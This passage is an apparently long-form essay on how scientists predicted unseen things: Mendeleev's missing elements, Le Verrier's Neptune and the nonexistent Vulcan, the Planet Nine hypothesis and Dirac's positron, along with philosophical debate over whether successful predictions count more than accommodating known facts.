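Mendeleev estimated densities from atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Zinc's atomic volume is 9 and arsenic's is 14. He gave eka-aluminium 11.5, halfway between them, and eka-silicon 13. Dividing their predicted atomic weights, 68 and 72, by these volumes gives densities of about 5.9 and 5.5.

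Mendeleev sometimes departed from the rule. Knowing when to do so was part of his skill, but he did not write down how he decided. The four neighbours of eka-boron (boron 11, yttrium 88, calcium 40 and titanium 48) have an average atomic weight of almost 47, but he predicted 44, the midpoint of calcium and titanium, which was closer to the true value. Scerri and Worrall find another unexplained departure for eka-aluminium and suggest that he had further assumptions he never disclosed.

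### The three discoveries

The table below sets some of his predictions, including three of the misses, beside modern measurements.

| Predicted element | Found as | Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium (1875) | Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
| | | Density (g/cm<sup>3</sup>) | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| | | Melting point | between indium (about 155 °C) and aluminium (660 °C) | 30 °C |
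| Eka-boron | Scandium (1879) | Atomic weight | 44 | 45.0 |
| | | Atoms in its oxide | 2 of metal to 3 of oxygen | the same |
| | | Hydrogen sulphide precipitates it | yes | no |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium (1886) | Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| | | Density (g/cm<sup>3</sup>) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| | | Melting | very hard to melt | melts at about 940 °C |

Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing that Mendeleev had predicted it as eka-aluminium. He identified the metal by its spectrum, the pattern of light it gives off. Mendeleev read his report and wrote to the French Academy of Sciences that the metal was eka-aluminium. Lecoq suspected Mendeleev of trying to claim the discovery, and always maintained that knowing the prediction would have hindered him.

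Lecoq first measured gallium's density as 4.7. Mendeleev objected that it should be about 5.9 and that the sample was probably impure. Lecoq purified more of the metal, measured again and got 5.9. Unlike the discovery of gallium, this second measurement was a new experiment in the sense used here, because Lecoq made it to test Mendeleev's prediction. It is probably the most impressive episode in the story, because Mendeleev had never seen the metal and correctly disputed a measurement by the only chemist who had a sample.

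### The predictions that failed

About half of the elements Mendeleev predicted, or a little less, turned out to exist. Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, wrote in a comment on Oxford University Press's blog that Mendeleev predicted 18 elements and chemists discovered 9 of them. *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (Lente, 2019), which draws on Scerri's book, lists 24 predictions, of which 10 correspond to real elements. The totals differ partly because some predictions were tentative. For example, the elements of atomic weight 8 and 22 appear only as question marks in an unpublished draft.

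Mendeleev also dropped a correct prediction. His first published table, from March 1869, has a gap at atomic weight 180 for a heavier relative of titanium and zirconium. He later put lanthanum there, but the place belongs to hafnium, which chemists found in 1923.

Lente traces most of the failures to the rare earths, a run of very similar metals that did not fit into the columns. Mendeleev continued his columns through their range of atomic weights, and so predicted eka-molybdenum (atomic weight 140), eka-niobium (146), eka-cadmium (155), eka-iodine (170) and eka-caesium (175). None of them exists. These five failures can reasonably be counted as one mistake, but then the successes should be grouped the same way, since eka-aluminium and eka-silicon were adjacent gaps that he filled by the same reasoning.

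Mendeleev made his last and worst predictions in a paper on the ether, the medium that physicists supposed carried light. He proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen. One was coronium, which people thought they had detected in the light of the Sun's corona. The other was the ether itself, which he named newtonium and took to be an extremely light, unreactive gas.

Mendeleev estimated newtonium's weight from the ratios between successive unreactive gases. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. These ratios rise by 0.59 and then by 7.35, so the second rise is 6.76 larger than the first. Lente reconstructs the next step by adding 6.76 again, which gives a third rise of 14.11 and a ratio of 23.6 between helium and newtonium. Helium weighs 4, so newtonium would weigh 4 divided by 23.6, or 0.17.

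Mendeleev's arithmetic for newtonium was as careful as his work on eka-silicon, but it had far less evidence to support it. Eka-silicon had known elements on all sides, while newtonium was beyond the end of the table. The method also assumed a parabola, which passes exactly through any three points, so a good fit showed nothing. The light attributed to coronium turned out to come from iron that had lost electrons.

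Mendeleev also failed to predict a whole family of elements, the noble gases. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced argon in 1895, with an atomic weight of about 40, where the table had no gap. Mendeleev suggested that it was a three-atom form of nitrogen, which would weigh 42. He gave this up when Ramsay found more such gases and proposed a new column for them between the halogens (chlorine's family) and the alkali metals (potassium's). Helium, neon, krypton and xenon fit the column well by weight. Argon's position required it to be lighter than potassium (39), but it is heavier. Mendeleev's 1904 table listed it as 38.

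### A law without a mechanism

Mendeleev's work did not explain why the properties of elements should repeat. He said in 1889 that "we do not comprehend the rationale of the periodic law", and compared it with gravity, whose cause was also unknown. According to the biographical entry *Mendeleev, Dmitry Ivanovich*, he later refused to accept that the electron was real, though the explanation for the periodic law depended on it.

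The explanation for the table's pattern began to come in 1913, six years after Mendeleev's death. Henry Moseley found that the X-rays an element emits follow a simple formula containing one whole number for each element. That number is the atomic number, the amount of positive charge in the nucleus. In the same year, Niels Bohr published a theory of how electrons are arranged in atoms. Elements in a column behave alike because their outermost electrons have similar arrangements.

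The correct order of the table is by atomic number, which puts tellurium (52) before iodine (53) and argon (18) before potassium (19) without adjusting any weights. It also shows how many elements are missing, since each missing whole number is a missing element. Mendeleev could not tell this from atomic weights alone because they rise by irregular steps, four units from calcium to scandium but less than one from vanadium to chromium. Cobalt and nickel have nearly the same weight, and the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz pointed out in 1881 that if cobalt had been unknown, chemists could never have predicted it from the table.

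Mendeleev could propose real elements without knowing why his periodic law held. But because he did not know why, he could not be sure which gaps in his table corresponded to real elements.

### Whether a prediction counts for more

Whewell and Mill, who disagreed about Kepler, also disagreed about prediction. Whewell thought that a theory gains more support from predicting unknown facts than from accounting for known ones. Mill replied that such predictions impress the "ignorant vulgar" and was amazed that scientists gave them much weight. If Whewell is right, reasoning over existing evidence supports a theory less than confirming new predictions can, even when the theory fits everything known.

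In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), the philosopher Patrick Maher used Mendeleev to argue that successful predictions support a theory more than fitting known facts does. In his account, chemists were sceptical of the 1871 predictions until Lecoq found gallium and Nilson found scandium, after which they confidently expected eka-silicon to be found too. Yet the number of elements that fitted the table had risen only from 62 to 64. Maher concluded that chemists must have been impressed because the last two were predicted. As evidence that their attitude had changed, he cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, before eka-silicon was discovered and named germanium.

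Scerri and Worrall printed the medal citation in full. It does not mention any new element. It praises the "marvellous regularity" among elements already known, and it honours Mendeleev jointly with Meyer, who had predicted no new elements. Newlands received the same medal in 1887, according to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*. A joint citation would naturally focus on what the two men had in common, so the omission of the predictions is weaker evidence than Scerri and Worrall suggest. But a society that thought the predictions decisive would hardly have given Meyer an equal share, so the medal is not good enough evidence for Maher's argument.

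For *The Reception of Mendeleev's Periodic Law in America and Britain* (1996), the historian Stephen Brush read late nineteenth-century journals and textbooks to find out why chemists accepted the law. He found that journals mentioned it much more often after the discovery of gallium, and concluded that many chemists did give extra credit for a predicted element. Yet he ranked the predictions third among their reasons for accepting the law, after its fit with known elements, which came first, and the corrected atomic weights. He joked that a predicted element did not count thirty-one times as much as a known one, as it would have had to for two predictions to match 62 known elements.

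Scerri and Worrall argue that Brush's own figures count against his view. Of 197 journal articles that mentioned the law between 1871 and 1890, 132 did not mention the confirmed predictions, and 33 of the 76 textbooks that covered the law left them out. But the early books could not have mentioned the confirmations, because the elements had not yet been discovered. Of the 32 textbooks from 1886 to 1890, 24 mentioned the predictions, which seems like a lot of attention for two or three scarce metals.

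In their own view, how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used it to build the theory, not on when it was discovered. A fact gives little support to a theory that was adjusted to fit it, but a fact that follows without adjustment counts as much as a prediction, even if people had known it for centuries. They therefore treat the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit as full support for general relativity. They ask whether gallium would really have supported the table less if Lecoq had found it in 1868.

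Beryllium is a good case for them. Nilson and Otto Petterson had argued for the higher atomic weight, but their own measurement of the density of beryllium chloride vapour supported Mendeleev's lower one. Beryllium had long been known, yet Mendeleev thought this confirmation mattered as much to the law as the discovery of scandium. The same standard rules out his excuse for gallium's melting point, because he produced a trend among neighbouring elements that supposedly required it after he knew that it was far too low.

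Scerri and Worrall's main example, the noble gases, is less convincing. They say the new column was a severe test because each gas had to fit between its neighbours by weight. Argon failed that test, but they are right that the column led Ramsay to predict neon in 1897, a year before he and Morris Travers found it.

The philosopher Peter Lipton has suggested another reason to value predictions: a theorist cannot have fudged a theory to fit a fact that nobody knew. Scerri and Worrall reply that experts can see whether a theory was fudged. That seems optimistic in Mendeleev's case because, by their own account, he never stated his law precisely, drew up some 65 different tables and departed from his averaging rule without saying why. If gallium had been known in 1868, readers could not easily have told whether he had arranged the table to fit it. That doubt does not arise because Lecoq did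 not discover gallium until 1875.

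## Neptune and Vulcan: unseen planets inferred from orbits

Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was more precise than any of Mendeleev's. He used Newton's law of gravity, which astronomers had tested for a century and a half, to tell observers where to look for an unknown planet. They found it on the first night. Thirteen years later he applied the same reasoning to Mercury and inferred another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

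### The trouble with Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016). These sightings began in 1690, so the record of the planet's positions covered more than one full 84-year orbit. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of its motion, could not fit a single orbit to both the old and new observations, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The gap between the computed and observed positions shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. It was typically 50 to 100 arcseconds, according to *Neptune's Orbit* (Sheehan and Young, 2021), so small that Brahe could hardly have detected it.

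Bouvard blamed careless early observers, but Uranus soon departed from his tables too. Others proposed that a comet had struck the planet around 1781, that a thin medium was slowing it, or that it had a massive moon. A single collision could not explain why the departures kept changing, and neither the medium nor the moon fitted the positions recorded over more than a century. The remaining explanations were that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus or that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun.

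Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845 at the urging of François Arago, the leading French astronomer. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) recounts that he recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations himself, and that Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit were still too large to be errors of observation. Le Verrier would consider changing the law of gravity only after every other cause had failed. People had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, he wrote, and closer study had always proved them wrong. This was a sensible argument, but it was based on past cases rather than on evidence about Uranus.

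### Working backwards to a planet

Calculating how a known planet disturbs its neighbour is laborious but direct. Le Verrier faced the inverse problem of finding an unknown planet from the disturbance it caused. He needed its mass, its mean distance from the Sun, the eccentricity of its orbit (how elongated it is, with 0 for a circle), the direction of the orbit's long axis, and the planet's position on some date. He also had to recalculate the orbit of Uranus, because astronomers had fitted it to positions that the unknown planet had disturbed, unknowingly building part of the disturbance into it.

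To make the problem manageable, Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was exact, that a single planet was responsible, and that it moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, as the other planets nearly do. He took his first value for the distance from Bode's rule, the one that Tao compared with Kepler's third law. In astronomical units (AU, the Earth's mean distance from the Sun), the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>

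with *n* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Uranus *n* is 6 and the rule gives 19.6, close to the true 19.2. For the next planet it gives 38.8. Nobody had a theoretical reason for the rule, as Arago himself pointed out later. Le Verrier began with twice the distance of Uranus, about 38 AU, and by his final calculation in August 1846 he had moved the planet in to 36.15 AU.

John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, was working independently on the same problem. According to Astronomy magazine (2022), he made six calculations, using circular orbits in the first two and relying on Bode's rule in all but the last. He published none of them until after the discovery, and his predicted positions spanned more than 20 degrees.

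The table compares the orbits Adams and Le Verrier predicted for Neptune with its actual orbit. Most of the figures come from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin et al., 2019). Adams's orbital period is calculated from his predicted distance using Kepler's third law.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (AU) | 36.2 | about 37 | 30.1 |
| Period (years) | 217 | about 225 | 165 |
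| Eccentricity | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Le Verrier had also given error limits for his prediction, saying that the planet's mean distance from the Sun had to be between 35.04 and 37.90 AU. Neptune's actual mean distance is far outside that range.

### The search in Berlin

French observers showed little interest, so on 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They first looked for an object with a visible disc but found none. D'Arrest then suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart of the region. Galle called out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them against the chart. Shortly after midnight they came to one that was not on it, and by the next night it had moved.

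The planet was 52 arcminutes from the position Le Verrier had given, less than twice the width of the full Moon. Le Verrier had proposed the planet and given good reasons to think it existed, and Galle's search established that it did.

The existing evidence included sightings of Neptune that nobody had recognized. The French astronomer Joseph Lalande had listed it as a star in 1795. James Challis, who began a secretive search at Cambridge in July 1846, saw it three times before Galle did but failed to compare his notes in time to notice that it had moved. Le Verrier did not need these sightings, because he could infer the planet from the disturbance of Uranus alone.

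### A happy accident?

Sears Cook Walker, of the US Naval Observatory, identified Lalande's sighting and used it to calculate a nearly circular orbit for Neptune, quite unlike Le Verrier's. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce checked the result. In March 1847 he told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet of Le Verrier's theory and that its discovery "must be regarded as a happy accident". *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) describes the alarm this caused among American scientists who wanted Europe's respect. Edward Everett, Harvard's president, asked Peirce to suppress the claim because it was so improbable, but Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable.

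Peirce accepted that the real Neptune could account for the motion of Uranus, but objected that Le Verrier had excluded its real distance and had been lucky with the date. As *Neptune after one orbit* explains, the predicted planet and the real one happened to lie in nearly the same direction in 1846. The predicted planet had a period of 217 years and would have fallen behind Neptune, whose period is 165 years, so an astronomer using the same prediction several decades later would have searched the wrong part of the sky.

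Le Verrier answered his critics in 1848 by saying that the calculation fixed the planet's direction better than its distance. If he had put the planet in the wrong direction, it would have pulled Uranus the wrong way, and no other adjustment could have made up for that. He had put it too far away, but had restored the strength of its pull by making it heavier. He added that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842, so nobody could expect the calculation to locate Neptune long afterwards.

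His claim roughly fits the numbers. Gravity is proportional to mass divided by the square of the distance. Le Verrier's estimate of Neptune's mass was 2.1 times too large, but that mass divided by the square of his estimate of the planet's mean distance from the Sun was only 1.4 times too large. The elongated orbit he calculated also helped, because it brought the planet in to about 33 AU in the 1840s, when Neptune was at about 30.

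Luck played some part, though. Sheehan and Young describe a 1990 reanalysis by H. M. Lai, C. C. Lam and Young. Neptune's period is within 2 per cent of twice that of Uranus, so its pulls recur at nearly the same points of the orbit and build up. The true disturbance was about ten times as large as the one Le Verrier and Adams worked from, because the orbit astronomers had fitted to Uranus already included most of it. A planet on exactly the opposite side of the sky would have explained Uranus's departures from that orbit almost as well. Sheehan and Young think it was "rather fortuitous" that both men found the right solution.

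Peirce still went too far in calling the discovery an accident. If Le Verrier had known of both solutions, he could have asked observers to search two small patches of sky, and they could have finished within a few months. The evidence on Uranus narrowed the search enough to make it short, though it didn't determine Neptune's orbit.

### Vulcan

Le Verrier became director of the Paris Observatory in 1854 and set out to recalculate the motions of all the planets, partly to check whether astronomers' picture of the solar system was complete. His best evidence came from Mercury, whose passages across the face of the Sun can be timed very precisely. He had 21 observations of these passages, made between 1697 and 1848. The observed times differed from his calculations by several minutes, an error he could not blame on observers of that quality.

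He found that one change removed the disagreement. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the other planets should move it by about 527 arcseconds a century. If he added another 38, all the observations agreed with the calculation to within a second. (The modern value for the excess is 43.)

He looked first for a cause among the known planets. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have accounted for the missing 38 arcseconds, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis too much. So in September 1859 he concluded that something unknown was acting on Mercury, either a planet closer to the Sun or a swarm of smaller bodies. He was puzzled that nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun.

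In December Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen exactly that on 26 March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, inspected his instruments and questioned him in detail, then gave the Academy of Sciences a favourable report. Le Verrier kept looking for Vulcan for years but never found it. Mercury's excess motion was real, but explaining it eventually took a new theory of gravity, general relativity.

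Mercury's motion also gave observers less to go on than that of Uranus had. By the formula in Batygin and colleagues, a planet inside Mercury's orbit moves the perihelion at a rate proportional to

*m* × *a*<sup>2</sup>

where *m* is the planet's mass and *a* its distance from the Sun. The observed excess fixes this product but neither quantity separately. A planet with three times the Earth's mass that went round the Sun every three days would do, and so, roughly, would one with a quarter of that mass at twice the distance. And because the excess accumulates steadily over many orbits, it gives no clue to where the planet is on any particular night. Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point a telescope for Neptune, but he could not do the same for Vulcan.

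### A hidden body or a wrong law

To calculate a planet's path, an astronomer needs a law of gravity and a list of the bodies that act on the planet. If the planet strays from the path, either the law or the list may be wrong. For both Uranus and Mercury, Le Verrier kept the law and added a body to the list, which was correct only for Uranus.

A small change to Newton's law of gravitation would have fitted the motion of Mercury's perihelion just as well as Vulcan did. Newton's force weakens as 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the distance. If it weakened as 1/*r*<sup>2+δ</sup> instead, with δ very small, a nearly circular orbit would turn by about 180 × δ degrees in each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so a δ of 0.00000016 gives the required 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury's perihelion alone gave no reason to prefer this law to a suitable Vulcan, and both explanations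 are false.

In November 1845 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, asked Adams whether the proposed planet also accounted for errors in the distance of Uranus from the Sun. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, he meant the question to distinguish between two explanations of Uranus's motion, a new planet and a failure of the inverse square law. Adams did not reply. Le Verrier answered the same question at once in June 1846, and Airy was impressed enough to start Challis on his search.

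Explaining the distances as well as the directions supported the existence of an unseen planet, but did not rule out every possible change to the law of gravity. Uranus was the most distant planet known, so no other planet could show whether gravity behaved differently that far out. Mercury posed the same difficulty because it was the closest known planet to the Sun.

Past experience supported Vulcan more strongly than it had supported Neptune, because by 1859 an unseen planet had already explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit. An astronomer who reasoned well from the available evidence would probably have agreed with Le Verrier both times. It is hard to find a mistake in Le Verrier's reasoning about Mercury that he hadn't also made about Uranus. The difference became clear only when observers found Neptune but failed to find Vulcan.

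### Planet X and Pluto

Neptune's discovery encouraged other astronomers to predict planets. Batygin and colleagues list proposals by Jacques Babinet, David Todd, Camille Flammarion and George Forbes, who predicted two planets. William Pickering predicted seven between 1909 and 1932, with masses from 0.045 to 20,000 times the Earth's. The best known prediction is Percival Lowell's Planet X, which he inferred from small discrepancies that remained in the motion of Uranus after astronomers had allowed for Neptune. He expected it to have about seven times the Earth's mass, and he died in 1916 without finding it.

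In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, continuing the search at Lowell's observatory in Arizona, found Pluto close to where Lowell had expected Planet X. Astronomers at first took it for Lowell's planet, but it was about six times fainter than predicted and too small to show a disc. By 1931 they had cut their estimate of its mass to about that of the Earth. They could first measure the mass reliably after Pluto's moon Charon was discovered in 1978. Pluto has about 0.002 Earth masses, roughly 1/3,200 of the mass predicted for Planet X, which is too little to have disturbed Uranus noticeably.

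Peirce's phrase fits Pluto much better than Neptune. In both cases an observer found a body near the predicted place, so a match in position alone cannot show that the reasoning was sound. Mass is a better test. William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton within three weeks of the planet's discovery, and astronomers could calculate from the moon's motion that Neptune had about half the mass Le Verrier had predicted. Neptune was also closer to Uranus than he had thought, so this smaller mass was enough to explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

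The discrepancies Lowell had tried to explain were not real. In 1993 the astronomer Myles Standish showed that the remaining discrepancies vanished when he used the mass of Neptune obtained from Voyager 2's flyby, which differed from the old value by only 0.5 per cent. An anomaly can therefore result from an error in one of the numbers used in the calculation, as well as from a hidden body or a wrong law. In this case, astronomers could not confidently correct the error from the old observations and needed a measurement from a spacecraft.

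### Planet Nine

Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of the California Institute of Technology proposed the current candidate, Planet Nine, in 2016. Their evidence was six icy bodies far beyond Neptune whose long, tilted orbits pointed roughly the same way. They suggested that a planet of about ten Earth masses was keeping the orbits aligned. Their 2019 review with colleagues estimated that the planet has 5 to 10 Earth masses and orbits 400 to 800 AU from the Sun.

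They think the planet would also explain why some distant bodies never come near Neptune and why others have steeply tilted or backward orbits. In a later study, they and two colleagues simulated billions of years of motion for 17 bodies that cross Neptune's orbit. According to Diario de Avisos' *Más allá de Neptuno hay algo*, the simulated orbits resembled the real ones much more closely when the model included Planet Nine.

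Whereas Le Verrier used one planet's path, which observers had measured for a century and a half, Batygin and Brown rely on a pattern in a small, unevenly collected sample of orbits. Astronomers can usually see such faint bodies only near the inner ends of their orbits, and only where they happen to have pointed a telescope, so the clustering may reflect where they looked.

Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026) found a way round this problem in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*. If astronomers know where a body is and the size, shape and plane of its orbit, its perihelion can lie in only two directions, one if the body is approaching the Sun and the other if it is receding. A survey is about equally likely to detect the body in either case. The method therefore identifies which direction is the real one for each body and tests whether the real ones tend to agree, so where the surveys looked makes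 no difference.

With 21 bodies on long-lasting orbits, this method gave a clustering of 2.7σ, where σ (one standard deviation) measures how far a result departs from what chance would produce. Adding four more bodies reduced this to 1.9σ, mostly because two of them, 2017 OF201 and 2023 KQ14, did not fit the pattern. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery. Siraj and colleagues also found that the data narrow the direction of the clustering only to about half the sky, so they think the maps astronomers have used to search for the planet are too narrow.

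If the clustering is not real, the strangest orbits still need an explanation, but it may not be a planet. In 2004, Brown and other colleagues argued that stars near the young Sun were the most likely cause of the orbit of Sedna, a body that never comes closer to the Sun than 76 AU. Those stars have since moved away, so if they were the cause, there would be no unseen body left to find.

No one has confirmed a sighting of Planet Nine. The Bulgarian news report *Пробив в търсенето на Деветата планета* describes how a team in Taiwan searched for it in existing data from two infrared satellites, IRAS from 1983 and AKARI from 2006. They looked for a faint source that had moved as far in 23 years as a planet 500 to 700 AU away would. They narrowed 22 possible matches to one, which had apparently moved by 47 arcminutes. The team calls it a target for further study and does not claim a discovery.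 Two positions are not enough to determine an orbit, and the two detections may be of different objects. If the candidate is real, however, Planet Nine was already recorded in 1983, much as Neptune was recorded in 1795 before anyone identified it as a planet.

The best chance of settling the matter is the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began work in June 2025 and scans the southern sky every few nights. La Opinión's *Por qué los científicos creen que están cerca de resolver el misterio* (2026) reports that astronomers expect it to find more than 40,000 new bodies beyond Neptune in ten years. Spider's Web's *Kosmiczny potwór otworzył oko. Rozpoczęło się polowanie na Dziewiątą Planetę* (2026) reports that its early data contained about 380 such bodies, including two whose orbits reach about 1,000 AU. *2026 ED138* (Holman, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger body, which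 Universe Today's *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate* places about 46 AU away.

Brown told the BBC that Rubin would either find Planet Nine or produce nearly irrefutable evidence of whether it exists, according to Exame's *Nono planeta no Sistema Solar?* (2026). He may be optimistic about finding the planet itself, which could be in the part of the northern sky that Rubin cannot see. But with thousands of new orbits, astronomers should at least be able to tell whether there is any clustering to explain.

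## Dirac: a particle predicted from an equation

Le Verrier inferred his planets from motions that did not match his calculations. Paul Dirac, a Cambridge physicist, had no such anomaly to explain when he predicted the positron, a positively charged particle as light as the electron, in 1931. He came to it through solutions of his own equation that he had at first told physicists to reject. Carl Anderson photographed the particle in California in 1932 without looking for it, and physicists took another year to agree that it was the one Dirac had described.

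### The equation of 1928

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. In the mid-1920s the theory did not yet obey special relativity, and for an electron in an atom it gave only half as many states as experimenters observed. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck accounted for the missing states by supposing that the electron spins and acts as a tiny magnet. Wolfgang Pauli and Charles Galton Darwin then added spin to the theory as an assumption. Dirac (1928), in *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, asked why the electron should fit this model, and set out to show that the missing states followed from relativity.

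In relativity, a particle's energy *E*, momentum *p* and mass *m* obey

*E*<sup>2</sup> = *p*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>2</sup> + *m*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>4</sup>

where *c* is the speed of light. Oskar Klein and Walter Gordon had turned this directly into a wave equation, but it contained the square of the energy. Dirac wanted the energy itself, because only then does the wave function at one moment determine the wave function at every later moment, as the general rules of quantum mechanics require. For motion along a line, he needed an equation of the form

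*E* = α*pc* + β*mc*<sup>2</sup>

Squaring it gives

*E*<sup>2</sup> = α<sup>2</sup>*p*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>2</sup> + β<sup>2</sup>*m*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>4</sup> + (αβ + βα)*pmc*<sup>3</sup>

This matches the relativistic formula if α<sup>2</sup> = 1, β<sup>2</sup> = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. No ordinary numbers satisfy all three conditions, because αβ and βα would be equal, so one of the numbers would have to be zero. But matrices, which are square arrays of numbers, can satisfy them, because the product of two matrices can depend on their order. In three dimensions Dirac needed four matrices, and the smallest that work have four rows and four columns, so the electron's wave function needed four components.

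Dirac had not assumed that the electron had spin, but his equation gave it exactly the spin and magnetic strength that Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had proposed. To a first approximation, the equation also gave the hydrogen energy levels that Darwin had already matched to experiment, including their fine structure (the small splitting of the spectral lines).

Physicists knew all these facts before 1928. By Scerri and Worrall's standard, known facts count fully in favour of a theory that nobody adjusted to fit them, and Dirac's equation had almost nothing to adjust. But the fine structure was weaker evidence than it looked. When other physicists solved the equation exactly for hydrogen, they got the same formula that Arnold Sommerfeld had derived in 1916 from the false assumption that electrons follow definite elliptical orbits.

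### Energies below zero

Taking the square root of the relativistic formula gives two answers:

*E* = ±√(*p*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>2</sup> + *m*<sup>2</sup>*c*<sup>4</sup>)

An electron at rest can have an energy of +*mc*<sup>2</sup> or −*mc*<sup>2</sup>, about 511,000 electronvolts above or below zero, and no free electron can have an energy in between. Before quantum theory, physicists could ignore the negative energies because energy changes smoothly in classical physics, so an electron that started above the gap could never get below it.

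Dirac pointed out in the 1928 paper that electrons can jump between energy states in quantum theory, so a disturbance would generally send some from positive to negative energy. Such an electron would seem to reverse its charge, which nobody had ever seen. His equation did not solve this problem. He wrote that half of its solutions "must be rejected" and admitted that the theory was still only an approximation.

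If states of ever lower energy were available, every electron ought to fall into them. Physicists could not simply discard these states. Creţu (2020) notes in *Diagnosing disagreements* that the Klein–Nishina formula for how electrons scatter radiation relied on negative energies as well as positive ones. Niels Bohr suggested that physicists might have to give up the conservation of energy. Dirac replied that he would sooner give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons.

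### Holes as protons, then as anti-electrons

In 1930, Dirac proposed a solution based on Pauli's exclusion principle, which allows only one electron in each state. If electrons already fill nearly all the negative-energy states, ordinary electrons can't fall into those filled states. Nobody would notice a uniformly filled "sea" of such electrons, but an empty state in it would show up as a hole. Because the hole is a missing negative charge and missing negative energy, it would behave like an ordinary particle with positive charge and positive energy.

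Dirac identified the holes with protons. The proton was the obvious candidate, since physicists then thought all matter consisted of electrons and protons. According to the biographical entry *Dirac, Paul*, he was also attracted by the idea of reducing matter to a single basic particle, which he called "the dream of philosophers". A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, but he hoped interactions among the electrons would account for the difference.

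J. Robert Oppenheimer objected that the electron in a hydrogen atom would quickly fall into such a hole and both would vanish, so hydrogen could not last. Hermann Weyl had suggested in 1929 that half of the solutions described the proton, as *An unknown story* (2007) recounts, but he now proved that a hole must have the same mass as an electron. *Observability, Unobservability and the Copenhagen Interpretation in Dirac's Methodology of Physics* (2019) portrays Dirac as not very impressed by the empirical objections but quick to accept the formal proofs. Even so, Dirac cited both when he changed his mind. Oppenheimer needed no new evidence for his argument, only the observation that ordinary matter survives.

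Dirac (1931), in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, adopted Oppenheimer's suggestion that all the negative-energy states are full. A hole, if one existed, would be "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. He called it the anti-electron. He supposed that protons had their own filled negative-energy states, which implied anti-protons.

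Dirac gave experimenters little help in finding either, and unlike Le Verrier, he gave them reasons to think a search would fail. Two gamma rays of at least half a million electronvolts each could create an electron and an anti-electron together, but the available sources were far too weak to do this at a noticeable rate. He did not expect anyone to find anti-electrons in nature, because they would soon meet electrons and vanish.

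Dirac also wrote in the 1931 paper that the best way forward was to generalize the mathematics of existing theory and only then ask what the new features meant physically. He offered the theory of holes as a small example of this method. In that case, he got the physical interpretation wrong at first. The equation did not change between 1928 and 1931, but he rejected its extra solutions, then took them for protons, and then for a new particle.

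### Anderson's photograph

Anderson was studying cosmic rays, radiation that reaches the Earth from space, under Robert Millikan at the California Institute of Technology. He used a cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. A magnetic field bends the trail one way for a positive particle and the other way for a negative one. But the trail of a positive particle moving down curves the same way as that of a negative particle moving up, so a physicist can tell from a photograph whether the particle was positive or negative only if he knows which way it was going.

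By November 1931 Anderson had about as many apparently positive tracks as negative ones. He attributed the positive tracks to protons, although many looked too thin. He also considered that they might be electrons moving upwards. In 1932 he put a 6-millimetre lead plate across the chamber. A particle loses energy in the lead and curves more tightly afterwards, which shows its direction.

Anderson said in his 1936 Nobel lecture that he had inserted the plate for this purpose. Leone and Robotti (2012), in *An uninvited guest*, found a different reason in the paper he wrote in June 1932: he wanted to see how lead scatters cosmic rays.

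In the best photograph, a particle entered the plate from below with an energy of 63 million electronvolts and came out with 23 million. The direction of its curve showed that its charge was positive. Above the plate, it travelled at least ten times as far as a proton with that curvature could have gone, so it had to be much lighter, with a mass close to the electron's. Anderson announced the result in *Science* in September 1932. The historian Xavier Roqué points out in his encyclopedia entry *Positron, Discovery of* that Anderson did not connect it with Dirac's theory.

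### Positrons that physicists misread

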